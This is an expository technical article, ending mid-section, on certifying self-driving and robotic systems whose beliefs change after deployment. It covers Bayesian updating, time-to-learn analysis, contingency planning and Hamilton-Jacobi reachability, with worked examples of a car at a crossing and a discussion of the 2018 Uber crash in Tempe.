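# Certifying AI systems whose beliefs will change after deployment

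## What a safety certificate says when the system keeps learning

A safety certificate for an automated system sets out a safety claim, the assumptions it rests on and the evidence for it. Engineers in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power have long written such documents, usually called "safety cases", mostly for machines whose behaviour stays the same after testing. Some systems now keep learning in use. They revise their estimates from new observations and act on the revised estimates, so their behaviour next year will depend on things nobody could test this year.

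*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a self-driving car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The car's software cannot yet tell whether the person is a pedestrian or is riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider stands on. In the simulation, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 metres per second and can turn back, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. If the person is 10 metres from the car's lane and the car needs 2 seconds to get past, the car can go if the person is a pedestrian, who would cover at most 4 metres in that time. It can't go if the person is on a Segway, because the rider could cover 16 metres.

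If the certificate has to hold for a Segway rider from start to finish, the car waits. But the software will usually have a much better estimate after another second of watching, so the car can start rolling forward now, provided it can still stop if the new estimate shows that it should. Anyone who certifies this behavior is relying on the car's learning, so they have to state how the software will revise its estimate, how quickly, and what happens if the estimate is wrong.

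### The parts of a certificate

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a safety case as a claim about a system in a particular operating context, backed by an argument and evidence. The argument holds only while the stated context holds. Their method mainly covers components whose training ends before deployment, and even for these they ask developers to keep a log of deployment assumptions, including the inputs the component is likely to receive. If a car keeps learning on the road, the log also needs an entry about that learning.

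Control theorists use the word "certificate" more narrowly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a mathematical function of the system's state whose properties, if they hold, prove that the system can stay safe. Such a function is very strong evidence within a certificate in the wider sense, but someone still has to list its assumptions alongside it, such as that the equations of motion are correct.

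The other terms from control theory still apply. The *state* is the list of quantities that, together with later actions, determines what happens physically. Here it consists of the car's position, heading, speed and turn rate, and the person's position. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. The *failure set* contains the states that count as safety failures, such as a collision or the car being off the road. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy is guaranteed to avoid the failure set.

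A state can lie outside both the set of failures and the set of states from which failure can be avoided. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second needs 15 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the whole road 10 metres ahead, the car has not yet crashed, but no policy can prevent the crash. A certifier who checks only for present failures therefore learns very little about whether the system can avoid future ones.

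A *safety filter*, also called a shield, checks each proposed action and replaces or blocks it if it is unsafe. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that tests whether an action would preserve safety, a *fallback* policy already shown to be safe, and an intervention scheme for actions that fail the test. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set. In principle this interferes least, but the motion becomes jerky if the main controller keeps steering toward the edge. At every step, other filters compute the safe action closest to the proposed one.

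A filter's *permissiveness* is how much it lets the system do, and this depends a good deal on the fallback. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the same construction to interactions between people and AI systems, points out that a weak fallback forces the filter to intervene often.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a filter that enforces hard constraints while a learning policy gets better at its task within them. The certificate can then rest on the filter alone, however much the policy changes, as long as the filter uses nothing that the system learns. In the crossing example, the filter does use something learned, because to let the car move early it has to consult the current estimate of who is crossing.

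### Belief and Bayes' rule

That estimate is a *belief*: the probabilities a system assigns to the hypotheses it cannot observe directly. The *learning rule* is the procedure that turns the present belief and a new observation into the next belief. The standard one is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an observed action $a$ and the two hypotheses "pedestrian" and "Segway",

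$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{ped}) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{ped})\, b(\text{ped})}{P(a \mid \text{ped})\, b(\text{ped}) + P(a \mid \text{seg})\, b(\text{seg})}.$$

The belief might start at 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.5 for a Segway rider. The person then takes a slow step, which has probability 0.4 if they are a pedestrian and 0.1 if they are on a Segway. Multiplying each starting belief by its likelihood gives 0.20 and 0.05, and dividing 0.20 by their sum gives an updated belief of 0.8 that the person is a pedestrian. Only the four-to-one ratio matters, so likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01 would give the same answer. A second such step raises the belief in a pedestrian to about 0.94, and a movement four times as likely from a Segway rider then returns it to 0.8.

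The multiplication is not in dispute, but the likelihoods are a modelling choice. Hu and colleagues used bell curves centred on the average action of each type, which are convenient but probably don't match how people walk. Better likelihoods would not fix a second problem, which is that someone who alternates between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements can keep the belief moving between 0.5 and 0.8 indefinitely, even though the software applies the rule correctly every time.

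### What can change after deployment

People use the word "learning" for at least three sorts of change, and a certificate has to treat them differently.

The belief can change under a fixed learning rule, as it does in the car. The update doesn't change the program, and since the analyst knows the rule in advance, they can in principle work out every belief it could produce from any sequence of observations.

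Stored data, such as a map, a customer's file, or the notes an AI agent keeps between jobs, can also change. The program again stays the same, but it reads different data, and the possible contents are often too varied to list beforehand.

The model's parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training sets, can also change. The system then has a new mapping from observations to actions. Test results for the old mapping support the new one only with further argument, which is why regulators have separate rules for updates to approved products. The same problem arises when engineers rewrite the learning rule by hand.

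The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes a coarser distinction between "learned" AI, which is static in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the agency concludes that assurance must address the learning itself, and it considers how to do this a research topic. A car with a fixed Bayes' rule fits neither label well, because its algorithm is static but its behaviour adapts. It probably matters more to a certifier whether the rule governing the change is known and fixed.

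A fatal crash gives some idea of how much can depend on that rule. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

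Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without it, the software predicted either that she would stay still or, when a label lasted long enough, that she would travel along the next lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's system reported no sensor failure. Its weak point was the procedure for carrying information from one moment to the next. The human operator was also looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the design held back braking for one second after the emergency began. The car also relied on a stored, detailed map of its test route. After the crash, Uber changed the procedure so that the software keeps an object's track when its label changes, which means any certificate for the earlier version would have described a different learner.

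### Guarding against everything, or against what seems plausible

A *fixed worst-case guarantee* holds against every behaviour in a set that the designers chose before deployment, whatever the system learns. A *belief-conditioned guarantee* holds against the behaviours that the system's belief leaves plausible, and its analysis accounts for future changes in that belief.

The fixed guarantee can stop the system from doing its job. A certifier who keeps adding behaviours to the set, because each addition looks prudent, ends up approving a car that doesn't move. In the larger of Hu and colleagues' two pedestrian simulations, a policy that guarded against every hypothesis failed to get through within 10 seconds in most trials.

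The belief-conditioned guarantee needs a definition of "plausible". Hu and colleagues ignore a hypothesis while its probability is below a threshold, for example 0.2. With the numbers above, one slow step leaves the Segway hypothesis at exactly 0.2, so the car still has to allow for it. A second slow step lowers it to about 0.06, and the car then has to guard only against a pedestrian's speeds. One Segway-like movement would bring the hypothesis back to 0.2, so the car must already have left room for that. To check this, the analyst tracks the physical state and the belief as one joint state. Lowering the threshold to zero restores the fixed worst case, so a designer can move gradually between the two kinds of guarantee.

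The designer gives up protection against misleading beliefs. The guarantee depends on an *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that the other agent's next action always fits some hypothesis to which the system gives at least the threshold probability. A Segway rider who dawdles for two steps and then suddenly moves forward at 8 metres per second breaks that assumption, so the guarantee lapses just when it is needed. Hu and colleagues tested the car against a simulated person controlled by a policy trained to cause failures. When they no longer required that person's actions to satisfy the assumption, the car's failure rate rose from 5.7 to 36.4 percent. Few pedestrians try to cause a collision, so those figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they do show how much of the safety depended on the assumption.

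### How strong the claim is

Each kind of guarantee can be stronger or weaker. The strongest covers every case, for example that from a given state the car avoids a collision whatever the person does within the stated limits. A weaker guarantee gives a probability over cases, for example that at most 3 percent of encounters end in failure, and is meaningless without a specified distribution of encounters. Often nobody can calculate that probability, so testers count the failures in a sample of encounters and state a bound on the failure rate with a statistical confidence.

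Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, works through such a case for the same crossing. The safety filter there is a neural network that only approximates the exact solution, so the every-case proof no longer applies. In 20,000 simulated encounters 438 ended in failure, or 2.19 percent. The certified failure rate is a little higher, at most 2.66 percent, with 99.999 percent confidence. The gap comes from the binomial formula. If the true failure rate is $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ independent runs is

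$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^{i} (1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Hu limits this chance to 1 in 100,000 and looks for the smallest $\epsilon$ that meets the limit. If the true rate were higher than 2.66 percent, a sample this good would turn up less than once in 100,000 attempts. The 2.66 percent is an upper bound on the rate across encounters, held with 99.999 percent confidence because testing could have drawn an unusually good sample.

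Hu states that the result holds over a distribution of encounters, not for every opponent. All the runs used one fixed adversary, and the method assumes that the filter's interventions do not change that distribution. Hu expects milder opponents to cause no more failures than this one, which is plausible but unproved. A proof that covers every case needs no distribution, but it does need the right set of behaviours, and a proof about the wrong set may be less useful than a decent sample.

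Whether the sample still applies also depends on what changes. Beliefs change during every simulated run, so the count of 438 already includes any harm those changes caused. If someone retrains the network or rewrites the learning rule, the 20,000 runs come from a system that is no longer in use. Changes to stored data are an intermediate case, because the runs cover only what was in memory at the time.

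Evidence for all these claims comes mostly from three techniques. Reachability analysis uses a model of the system to compute the states from which a policy can avoid failure, whatever other agents do within stated limits. Planning over beliefs chooses actions both for their physical effects and for what they will let the system infer later, and it can bound the probability of failure. Runtime monitoring checks during operation whether the certificate's assumptions still hold and switches to a fallback when they don't. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that evidence from before deployment always leaves a gap that monitoring has to cover, though they concede that some properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour that no monitor can observe in time.

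## Describing how the system learns

Reachability analysis and planning over beliefs both start from a description of how a system changes from one moment to the next. For the car, engineers already have half of it: a function $f$ that takes the present physical state and everyone's actions and returns the next physical state. The learning rule can take the same form,

$$b_{t+1} = f_L(b_t, y_t),$$

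where $b_t$ is the belief at time $t$, $y_t$ is the new observation and $f_L$ is the learning rule. Bayes' rule, with its likelihoods filled in, is one such function. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, stacked the two functions into one:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} f(x_t, u_t) \\ f_L(b_t, y_t) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z_t = (x_t, b_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the physical state, $u_t$ the actions and $z_t$ the joint state. In the crossing example, the joint state has eight numbers: seven physical ones and the probability that the person is a pedestrian. In the 2021 version, the robot only watches. Hu and colleagues added the robot's own actions, so their analysis can also rely on moves that make the other person easier to identify.

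The equation works only if the state $b_t$ contains everything the software carries forward, including any timer, running average or record of where an object has been. For Uber's test car, the state would have had to include both the current label and the stored track, because a change in the label erased the track.

A belief can be a best estimate and a covariance instead of a list of probabilities. The covariance is a table of how large the errors probably are and how they vary together. Many vehicles estimate their position this way, using a Kalman filter. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) takes such an estimator as given and fixed, and adds both its estimate and its covariance to the state. Because future measurements are unknown, the paper lets each one differ from the estimator's prediction by up to three standard deviations, in whichever direction does the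 most harm.

One of their simulated cars finds its position from a beacon whose readings get noisier with distance, so where the car drives affects how much it knows. A safety filter that treated the position estimate as exact let the car collide in 61.3 percent of 2,000 runs. A fixed margin wide enough for the largest uncertainty prevented every collision, and so did a filter computed on the joint state. The joint-state filter intervened in 29 percent of time steps, compared with 49 percent for the fixed margin, but it needed a state of nine numbers instead of three. It guarantees at least a 98.9 percent chance of being clear of the obstacle at any one moment, but does not bound the chance of a collision at some point during the drive.

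### What the certifier has to fix

An analysis of one $f_L$ does not apply to any other. The certifier therefore needs five things from the developer, and must revisit the analysis if any of them later changes.

The list of hypotheses comes first, because the system can't learn anything that isn't on it. If the list contains only "pedestrian" and "Segway" and the person is on a bicycle, the two probabilities will still add up to 1, and one of them may get close to 1.

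The observation model supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule, including the effect of sensor noise. It is probably the item developers are most tempted to adjust after a bad test.

The prior is the belief at the start of an encounter. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, the car begins with a probability of 0.92 that the person will not cross the road and 0.01 for each of eight other destinations. It ignores destinations with a probability below 0.05, so it starts out ignoring all eight. When the person crosses, a planner that has permanently dropped the eight destinations hits the person after 6.7 seconds, while a policy that readmits a destination when its probability recovers gets past safely. This is a single trial, but the mechanism is general, because under Bayes' rule a prior of exactly zero never recovers, whatever the car sees.

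The last two items are the update rule and how often it runs. The frequency is more than a hardware detail because it affects how fast the belief changes. Suppose the developer fitted the likelihoods to observations 0.1 seconds apart, and someone later installs a camera twice as fast. Two frames 0.05 seconds apart show nearly the same movement, but applying Bayes' rule to each frame counts them as separate evidence. The belief then changes about twice as fast in response to the same behaviour, so the car becomes confident sooner without having learned any more.

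### How long learning can take

With these items fixed, the certifier can work out how soon the system will know what it needs to know, which Bajcsy and colleagues call the time-to-learn. They treat the data as the control input. Just as a sequence of control inputs steers a vehicle to a destination, a sequence of observed human actions moves the belief to a target, such as a probability of at least 0.9 that the other driver is going straight. The robot doesn't control the person, but the certifier can find which sequences of actions would bring the belief to the target soonest and which would take longest.

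Dynamic programming finds both by working backwards. The analyst marks every joint state in which the belief has already reached 0.9. Next come the states from which every allowed action leads to a marked state, since these need at most one more observation. Repeating this gives the states that need at most two, three and so on. For the best case, "every allowed action" becomes "some allowed action". If $l(z)$ is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the belief has reached its target, the worst-case calculation over a horizon $T$ with time step $\Delta t$ is

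$$V^t(z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V^{t+\Delta t}\big(f(z,u)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V^T(z) = l(z),$$

where $f$ is now the stacked function and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of actions that the person may take. The worst-case time-to-learn from a starting state $z^0$ is the smallest $t$ for which $V^{T-t}(z^0) \le 0$. The analyst repeats the calculation for each hypothesis and keeps the longest time, because the car doesn't know in advance which hypothesis is true.

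A simple case can be worked out by hand. A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If each observation favours the truth by 1.3 to 1, the odds after $n$ observations are $1.3^n$ to 1. Eight observations give odds of 8.2 to 1, a belief of 0.89, and the ninth gives 10.6 to 1, or 0.91, so the car needs nine observations to reach 0.9. From a prior of 0.1 it needs 17. If each observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and a belief that starts at 0.5 stays there regardless of the number of observations.

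The worst case therefore depends on the least helpful observation in $\mathcal{U}$, and somebody has to decide what goes into that set. If the person may do anything at all, they can imitate the wrong hypothesis forever, and the worst-case time is usually infinite. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose probability, given the person's true intention, is at least some cut-off $\delta$. Some invented numbers for a driver who is in fact going straight show how much depends on the cut-off:

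| Steering | Probability if going straight | Probability if turning left | Ratio in favour of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Left | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.35, only "none" remains and the worst case is nine steps. With a cut-off of 0.25, the driver may also steer left every time, and the car never learns the truth.

The worst case of nine steps is also shorter than the average for a driver who follows the table exactly. Such a driver steers left 30 percent of the time, and each time the belief falls back. Averaged over all three actions, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.09 per step and has to rise by 2.2, which takes about 25 steps on average. The worst case is shorter because the cut-off excludes behaviour that is common under the model. A certifier who is given a time-to-learn should also ask for the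 cut-off and for the share of real people's actions that fall below it.

The best case shows how quickly the system can possibly react, and a certificate can't assume that it reacts any faster. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a robot in a bookshop. The robot assumes that people are walking to the door, but it also considers the hypothesis that this assumption doesn't explain the person in front of it. Starting from even odds, it needed at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds (two to six observations) to become 90 percent sure that its assumption had failed, depending on where the person stood. It took longest in cramped corners, where almost any step that avoids the shelves is also a plausible step towards the door.

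The method also works for learners that don't use Bayes' rule. The same researchers applied it to one that adjusts a single number by gradient descent, the step-by-step correction also used to train neural networks. The number estimated the weight a person gives to avoiding obstacles as opposed to reaching a goal. Starting from 0.9, the learner needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1, even with the most helpful data. Starting from 0.25, it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. The designer can choose the starting value freely, so changing it was an easy way to make the system learn faster.

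### An intersection

The time-to-learn matters most for *contingency planning*, in which a vehicle prepares one plan for each hypothesis, all with the same opening. This shared opening, or trunk, has to be safe under every hypothesis. At the branching time, the vehicle picks the plan for the hypothesis it now believes and stops accounting for the others. If the branching time is zero, the vehicle commits to its first guess immediately, whereas a plan that never branches has to be safe under every hypothesis throughout.

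Bajcsy and colleagues tested three choices in simulation. An autonomous car has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while facing a human-driven car that may go straight or turn left. The autonomous car updates its belief about the driver's goal by Bayes' rule every 0.0891 seconds and treats a goal as certain once its probability reaches 0.9. The first choice is to guard against both manoeuvres throughout, the second is to branch at a guessed 0.33 seconds, and the third is to branch at the worst-case time-to-learn, computed with a cut-off of 0.27. The researchers varied both cars' starting speeds, the other driver's goal and the prior.

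| Branching time | Prior | Mean distance left to goal | Mean smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none needed | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Guessed, 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Guessed, 0.33 s | uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Guessed, 0.33 s | wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Computed worst case | correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Computed worst case | uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Computed worst case | wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

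A negative gap means that the cars crashed. The guessed time allows only three observations, which is too few to correct a wrong prior. With the computed time, a wrong prior reduced the car's progress by about 3 metres and barely reduced its clearance, and the car still got further than the one that never branched. For a certifier, this is the most attractive feature of the result, because nobody can promise that the prior will be right.

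However, the gaps are averages. With the computed time, their standard deviation was about 0.8 metres, so a mean of 0.55 metres doesn't establish that every run stayed clear. The model also gives the other driver only three steering actions, and a cut-off of 0.27 can exclude two of them with a combined probability of up to 54 percent. Bajcsy and colleagues chose this cut-off so that the adversarial driver would eventually have to finish the manoeuvre. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show how often real drivers do what the analysis left out.

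### Time needed and time available

There are better rules of thumb than the poor guess of 0.33 seconds. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes one. For each hypothesis, the planner predicts the person's path, runs the belief update as if the person had already followed it, and notes when the uncertainty becomes small. It branches at the latest of these times, which it recomputes at every step. The method assumes that the person follows the prediction exactly and never changes their mind, so it estimates a typical learning time and gives no bound. It still kept failures below 1 percent in simulations of a jaywalker and of overtaking on a highway. It would be an odd basis for a certificate on its own, but it needs little enough computation to run on the road.

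The car must also be able to wait that long. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that computes the last moment at which every prepared plan is still physically possible. In one simulated intersection with 12 other road users, the car needed 1.7 seconds to become certain enough, but its plans stayed compatible for only 0.9 seconds, because one required accelerating and another braking. The planner then replaced the faster plan with a more cautious one that left more time. Without this check, the car failed to cross safely. The check made less difference in 100 simulated merges, raising completed merges from 94 to 96 with no collisions either way. A certificate for a contingency planner should state how long the car needs to become certain enough and how long its plans stay compatible,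 and show that the first time is no longer than the second.

A single branching time is too crude when several people are nearby, because the car may work out what one person is doing well before it works out what another is doing. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate branching time and re-estimates all of them from the belief at every step. In 100 simulated encounters with two people, this raised the share in which the robot passed both people safely and in time from 66 to 94 percent. Some of the remaining failures were safety violations that occurred when the planning software ran out of iterations before its plans agreed, which no analysis of the learning rule would have caught.

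All these branching times are forecasts of a future belief. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rely heavily on accurate predictions with well-calibrated uncertainty. It is safer to check the actual belief when the branching time arrives, and to keep a fallback in case that belief is still below 0.9. The vehicle must also be able to revise its belief afterwards. In the smaller of Hu and colleagues' pedestrian simulations, a contingency planner that discarded unlikely hypotheses failed in 3.1 percent of 1,000 trials. A policy computed on the joint state, which allows for an unlikely hypothesis becoming likely again, failed in none as long as the inference hypothesis held.

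### When nobody can write the rule down

Many self-driving systems predict traffic with a neural network, so $f_L$ has no short formula. Hu and colleagues used Motion Transformer, a network trained on recorded traffic. It takes the last 1.1 seconds of a scene and returns 64 possible paths for another car over the next 8 seconds, each with a probability. These predictions serve as the belief because they change as the scene unfolds. Each path contributes two numbers for the action it implies and one for its probability, for a total of 192. The physical state adds eight more.

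Working backwards through all the joint states is infeasible at this size, because even ten values for each of the 200 numbers would require a table with $10^{200}$ entries. Hu and colleagues instead ran the network at every step of a simulation in which the car's policy and an opponent's policy trained against each other. This method requires only being able to query the network, but the resulting policy has no theoretical guarantee.

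The 200 numbers aren't a complete joint state either, because they leave out the history the network uses. It predicts from 1.1 seconds of history, not from its own last prediction, so two scenes with identical predictions now can have different ones a moment later. Hu and colleagues also found that small departures from the expected action could quickly and dramatically shift the predictions, so testing one driving pattern may reveal little about a very similar one.

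Queries can still give a lower bound on the worst-case learning time, but the certifier needs an upper bound. If a search through simulated encounters finds one in which the network takes 3 seconds to recognise a left turn, the worst case is at least 3 seconds. Without a formula, the upper bound has to come from statistics over a stated distribution of encounters, as with Hu's 20,000 runs.

The list of things to fix changes as well. It now includes the network's parameters, the length of history it receives, the format of the map, the rate of queries, and the ordinary code that turns predictions into limits on the other driver. Hu and colleagues merged overlapping paths, dropped any with a probability below 0.05, and let the driver depart from each remaining path by up to 2 metres per second squared in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. If a developer raised that 0.05 to 0.1, the network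 would be the same, but the car would stop guarding against some of the behaviour that the certificate covers.

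## Computing guarantees by reachability analysis

To find the safe set, reachability analysis starts from a margin function $g(x)$, which is negative when the state $x$ lies in the failure set and otherwise measures how far the state is from failure. For a car approaching a wall, $g$ can be the distance to the wall in metres.

### The value of a state

The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as well as it can. That smallest margin comes either now or later. If it comes later, it is the value of the next state, which the system should make as large as possible. With $u^e$ for the system's own action and $f$ for the equation of motion, this gives

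$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u^e} V\big(f(x,u^e)\big) \Big\}.$$

Take the earlier car, which travels at 15 metres per second and can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second. If the wall is 20 metres ahead, full braking takes the car 11.25 metres in the first second and 3.75 metres in the next, stopping it 5 metres short. The current margin is 20, but the value is 5. If the wall is 10 metres ahead, the margin is 10 and the value is −5. The safe set consists of the states with a value of zero or more. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains that this equation supplies both halves of a safety filter, with $V$ as the monitor and the action that achieves the maximum as the fallback.

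When somebody else is on the road, their action $u^o$ also affects the next state. The analyst chooses a set $\mathcal{U}^o$ of actions to allow for and assumes the most harmful one:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o \in \,\mathcal{U}^o} V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who wrote about such games at the RAND Corporation in 1954. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the other person is assumed to pick their action after seeing the car's. Real people don't have that advantage, so any error from this assumption overstates the danger.

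If the value is zero or more, the car has an action that keeps it zero or more, whatever the other person does within $\mathcal{U}^o$. The same is then true at every later step, so a car that always takes such an action never enters the failure set. This proof of safety uses no probabilities, but it assumes that $f$ is correct and that the other person stays within $\mathcal{U}^o$.

To solve the equation, a computer lays a grid over the states, sets $V$ equal to $g$ everywhere and applies the right-hand side over and over. After $k$ rounds, each number is the worst margin over the next $k$ steps. The numbers can only fall, and once they stop changing the calculation is finished. In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to a partial differential equation,

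$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u^e}\min_{u^o} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u^e,u^o),\ \ g(x) - V \Big\} = 0,$$

which belongs to a family that physicists know as Hamilton–Jacobi equations. Engineers therefore call the whole approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

A parked car satisfies all of this. To require progress as well, Hu and colleagues add a function $\ell(x)$ that is zero or more only at the destination:

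$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max\big\{\, \ell(x),\ \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o \in \,\mathcal{U}^o} V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \big\} \Big\}.$$

Now a state has a value of zero or more only if the car can reach its destination without failing on the way.

### Which actions to guard against

For the crossing, Hu and colleagues build $\mathcal{U}^o$ from velocity ranges. Both types of person can move along the road at up to 0.75 metres per second. Across the road their ranges differ, with negative numbers pointing the way the person is crossing:

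| Type | Velocity across the road | Furthest forward in 2 s | Furthest back in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | −2 to 2 m/s | 4 m | 4 m |
| Segway rider | −8 to 0 m/s | 16 m | 0 m |
| Could be either | −8 to 2 m/s | 16 m | 4 m |

A person who hasn't yet reached the car's lane poses the most danger if they are riding a Segway, but a person who has just left the lane poses a danger only if they are a pedestrian, because only a pedestrian can turn back.

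Suppose the person has just left the lane. The car is 5 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second, so with the same brakes it needs 6.7 metres to stop. Its front is exactly 6.7 metres from the person's path, and it must either brake or commit. To get its whole length past the path, it must travel 11.7 metres, which takes 1.17 seconds. The software gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 and ignores hypotheses below 0.2.

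A fixed worst case always allows for a pedestrian coming back towards the lane. A pedestrian can cover 2.3 metres in 1.17 seconds, so the car commits only if the person is more than 2.3 metres from the lane.

Many systems instead use a replaced bound: they guard against whatever the current belief allows, treat that belief as permanent in the analysis, and recompute when it changes. With "pedestrian" at 0.01, the bound covers only Segway riders, who can't reverse, so the car commits to passing however close the person is. Suppose the person is 1 metre from the lane and stands still, which a Segway rider can also do. If standing still is four times as likely from a pedestrian and the software updates every 0.1 seconds, three updates move the odds from 1 to 99 up to 64 to 99, a probability of 0.39, and the bound must cover pedestrians again. The car is now 3.7 metres from the person's path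 and can't stop in time. It needs another 0.87 seconds to get past, during which a pedestrian can come back 1.7 metres, far enough to enter the lane. The new bound is correct, but the car has no safe action left.

An analysis that includes future updates finds this sequence beforehand. The person has to stand still for 0.3 seconds before the software allows for them turning back, which leaves them 0.87 seconds, enough time to cover 1.7 metres. The car therefore commits only if the person is more than 1.7 metres from the lane. If they are 2 metres away, it drives on, though it would brake under the fixed worst case. If they are 1 metre away, it brakes, though it would have been trapped under the replaced bound. In this case, the car gains 0.6 metres by using its belief.

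### Replacing the guarantee as the belief changes

Replacing a bound preserves the guarantee as long as each new bound lies inside the old one, because the old guarantee already covered everything the new bound allows. Replacement can invalidate the guarantee only when the bound grows, as it does when a discarded hypothesis returns.

Engineers routinely replace error bounds. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how, after a design change, they can enlarge the set of modelled errors by a margin based on judgment or experience, then repeat the reachability analysis to check whether the reachable states are still far enough from danger. This is reasonable on a test bench, where the product doesn't have to operate until the analysis is finished.

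A moving system can't wait for a new guarantee to be computed. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) put the time needed to compute a new bound and guarantee at seconds or minutes, during which the old guarantee might become invalid. Its safety filter therefore intervenes both at the edge of the safe set and when the observed motion casts doubt on the model. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) avoids this delay by making the changing quantity an input to the analysis, so the system can switch sets quickly, but it gives no formal guarantee that the sets are correct.

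Since then, the wait has become very short for small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard pursuit problem with a three-number state in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, or 112 times a second. This speed helps when wind or road friction drifts slowly. It wouldn't have helped the car at the crossing, which passed its last stopping point 0.3 seconds before the bound grew. Even an instant calculation would have come too late for the car to stop.

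Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated an intersection using Motion Transformer. One of their comparison planners took fresh predictions at every step but treated them as settled. It failed every test against an adversarial driver, who could shift the predictions with small movements. It had no trouble when the other car replayed a recorded human drive, so ordinary test data might never have exposed the weakness. These tests illustrate the mechanism, but they covered only one intersection and so give little evidence of how often it matters.

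A designer can also leave a safety margin for the next belief update. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) deals with objects that are already inside the failure set when they come into view, where no action at that moment can fully compensate. Its filter enforces a risk limit of $\tau - \epsilon$, which is stricter than the required limit $\tau$. The required limit then still holds after any update that raises the belief's total weight on the failure set by at most $\ln\big(1 + \epsilon/(1-\tau)\big)$. For example, tightening a limit of 0.10 to 0.05 covers a rise of about 0.054. A larger rise breaks the guarantee, so the certifier would need separate evidence on how often larger rises occur.

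A fixed margin can also run out during a single encounter. Paudel and Borquez simulated a vehicle evading a pursuer that it could track only through noisy measurements. Two filters added a constant margin for the measurement error, and the pursuer still caught the vehicle in 4.1 to 10.7 percent of runs, depending on the margin and the starting uncertainty. Corrections kept pushing the estimate into the margin, even when the vehicle evaded as well as it could. A filter computed on the joint state, which allows for those corrections in advance, reduced captures to between 0.1 and 2.5 percent of runs. However, it intervened in at least 91 percent of runs, partly because the researchers had deliberately simulated a poor sensor.

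### The Deception Game

The analysis by Hu and colleagues accounts for future updates to beliefs over a list of hypotheses. They call their method the Deception Game because the other agent may gain by misleading the car.

Each hypothesis $\theta$ comes with a set $\mathcal{U}^o_\theta(x)$ of actions that an agent of that type can take, and a threshold $\epsilon_\theta$. The *inferred action set* collects the actions of every hypothesis that reaches its threshold:

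$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \,\ge\, \epsilon_\theta} \mathcal{U}^o_\theta(x), \qquad z = (x,b).$$

For the crossing, with both thresholds at 0.2, the rule gives three ranges:

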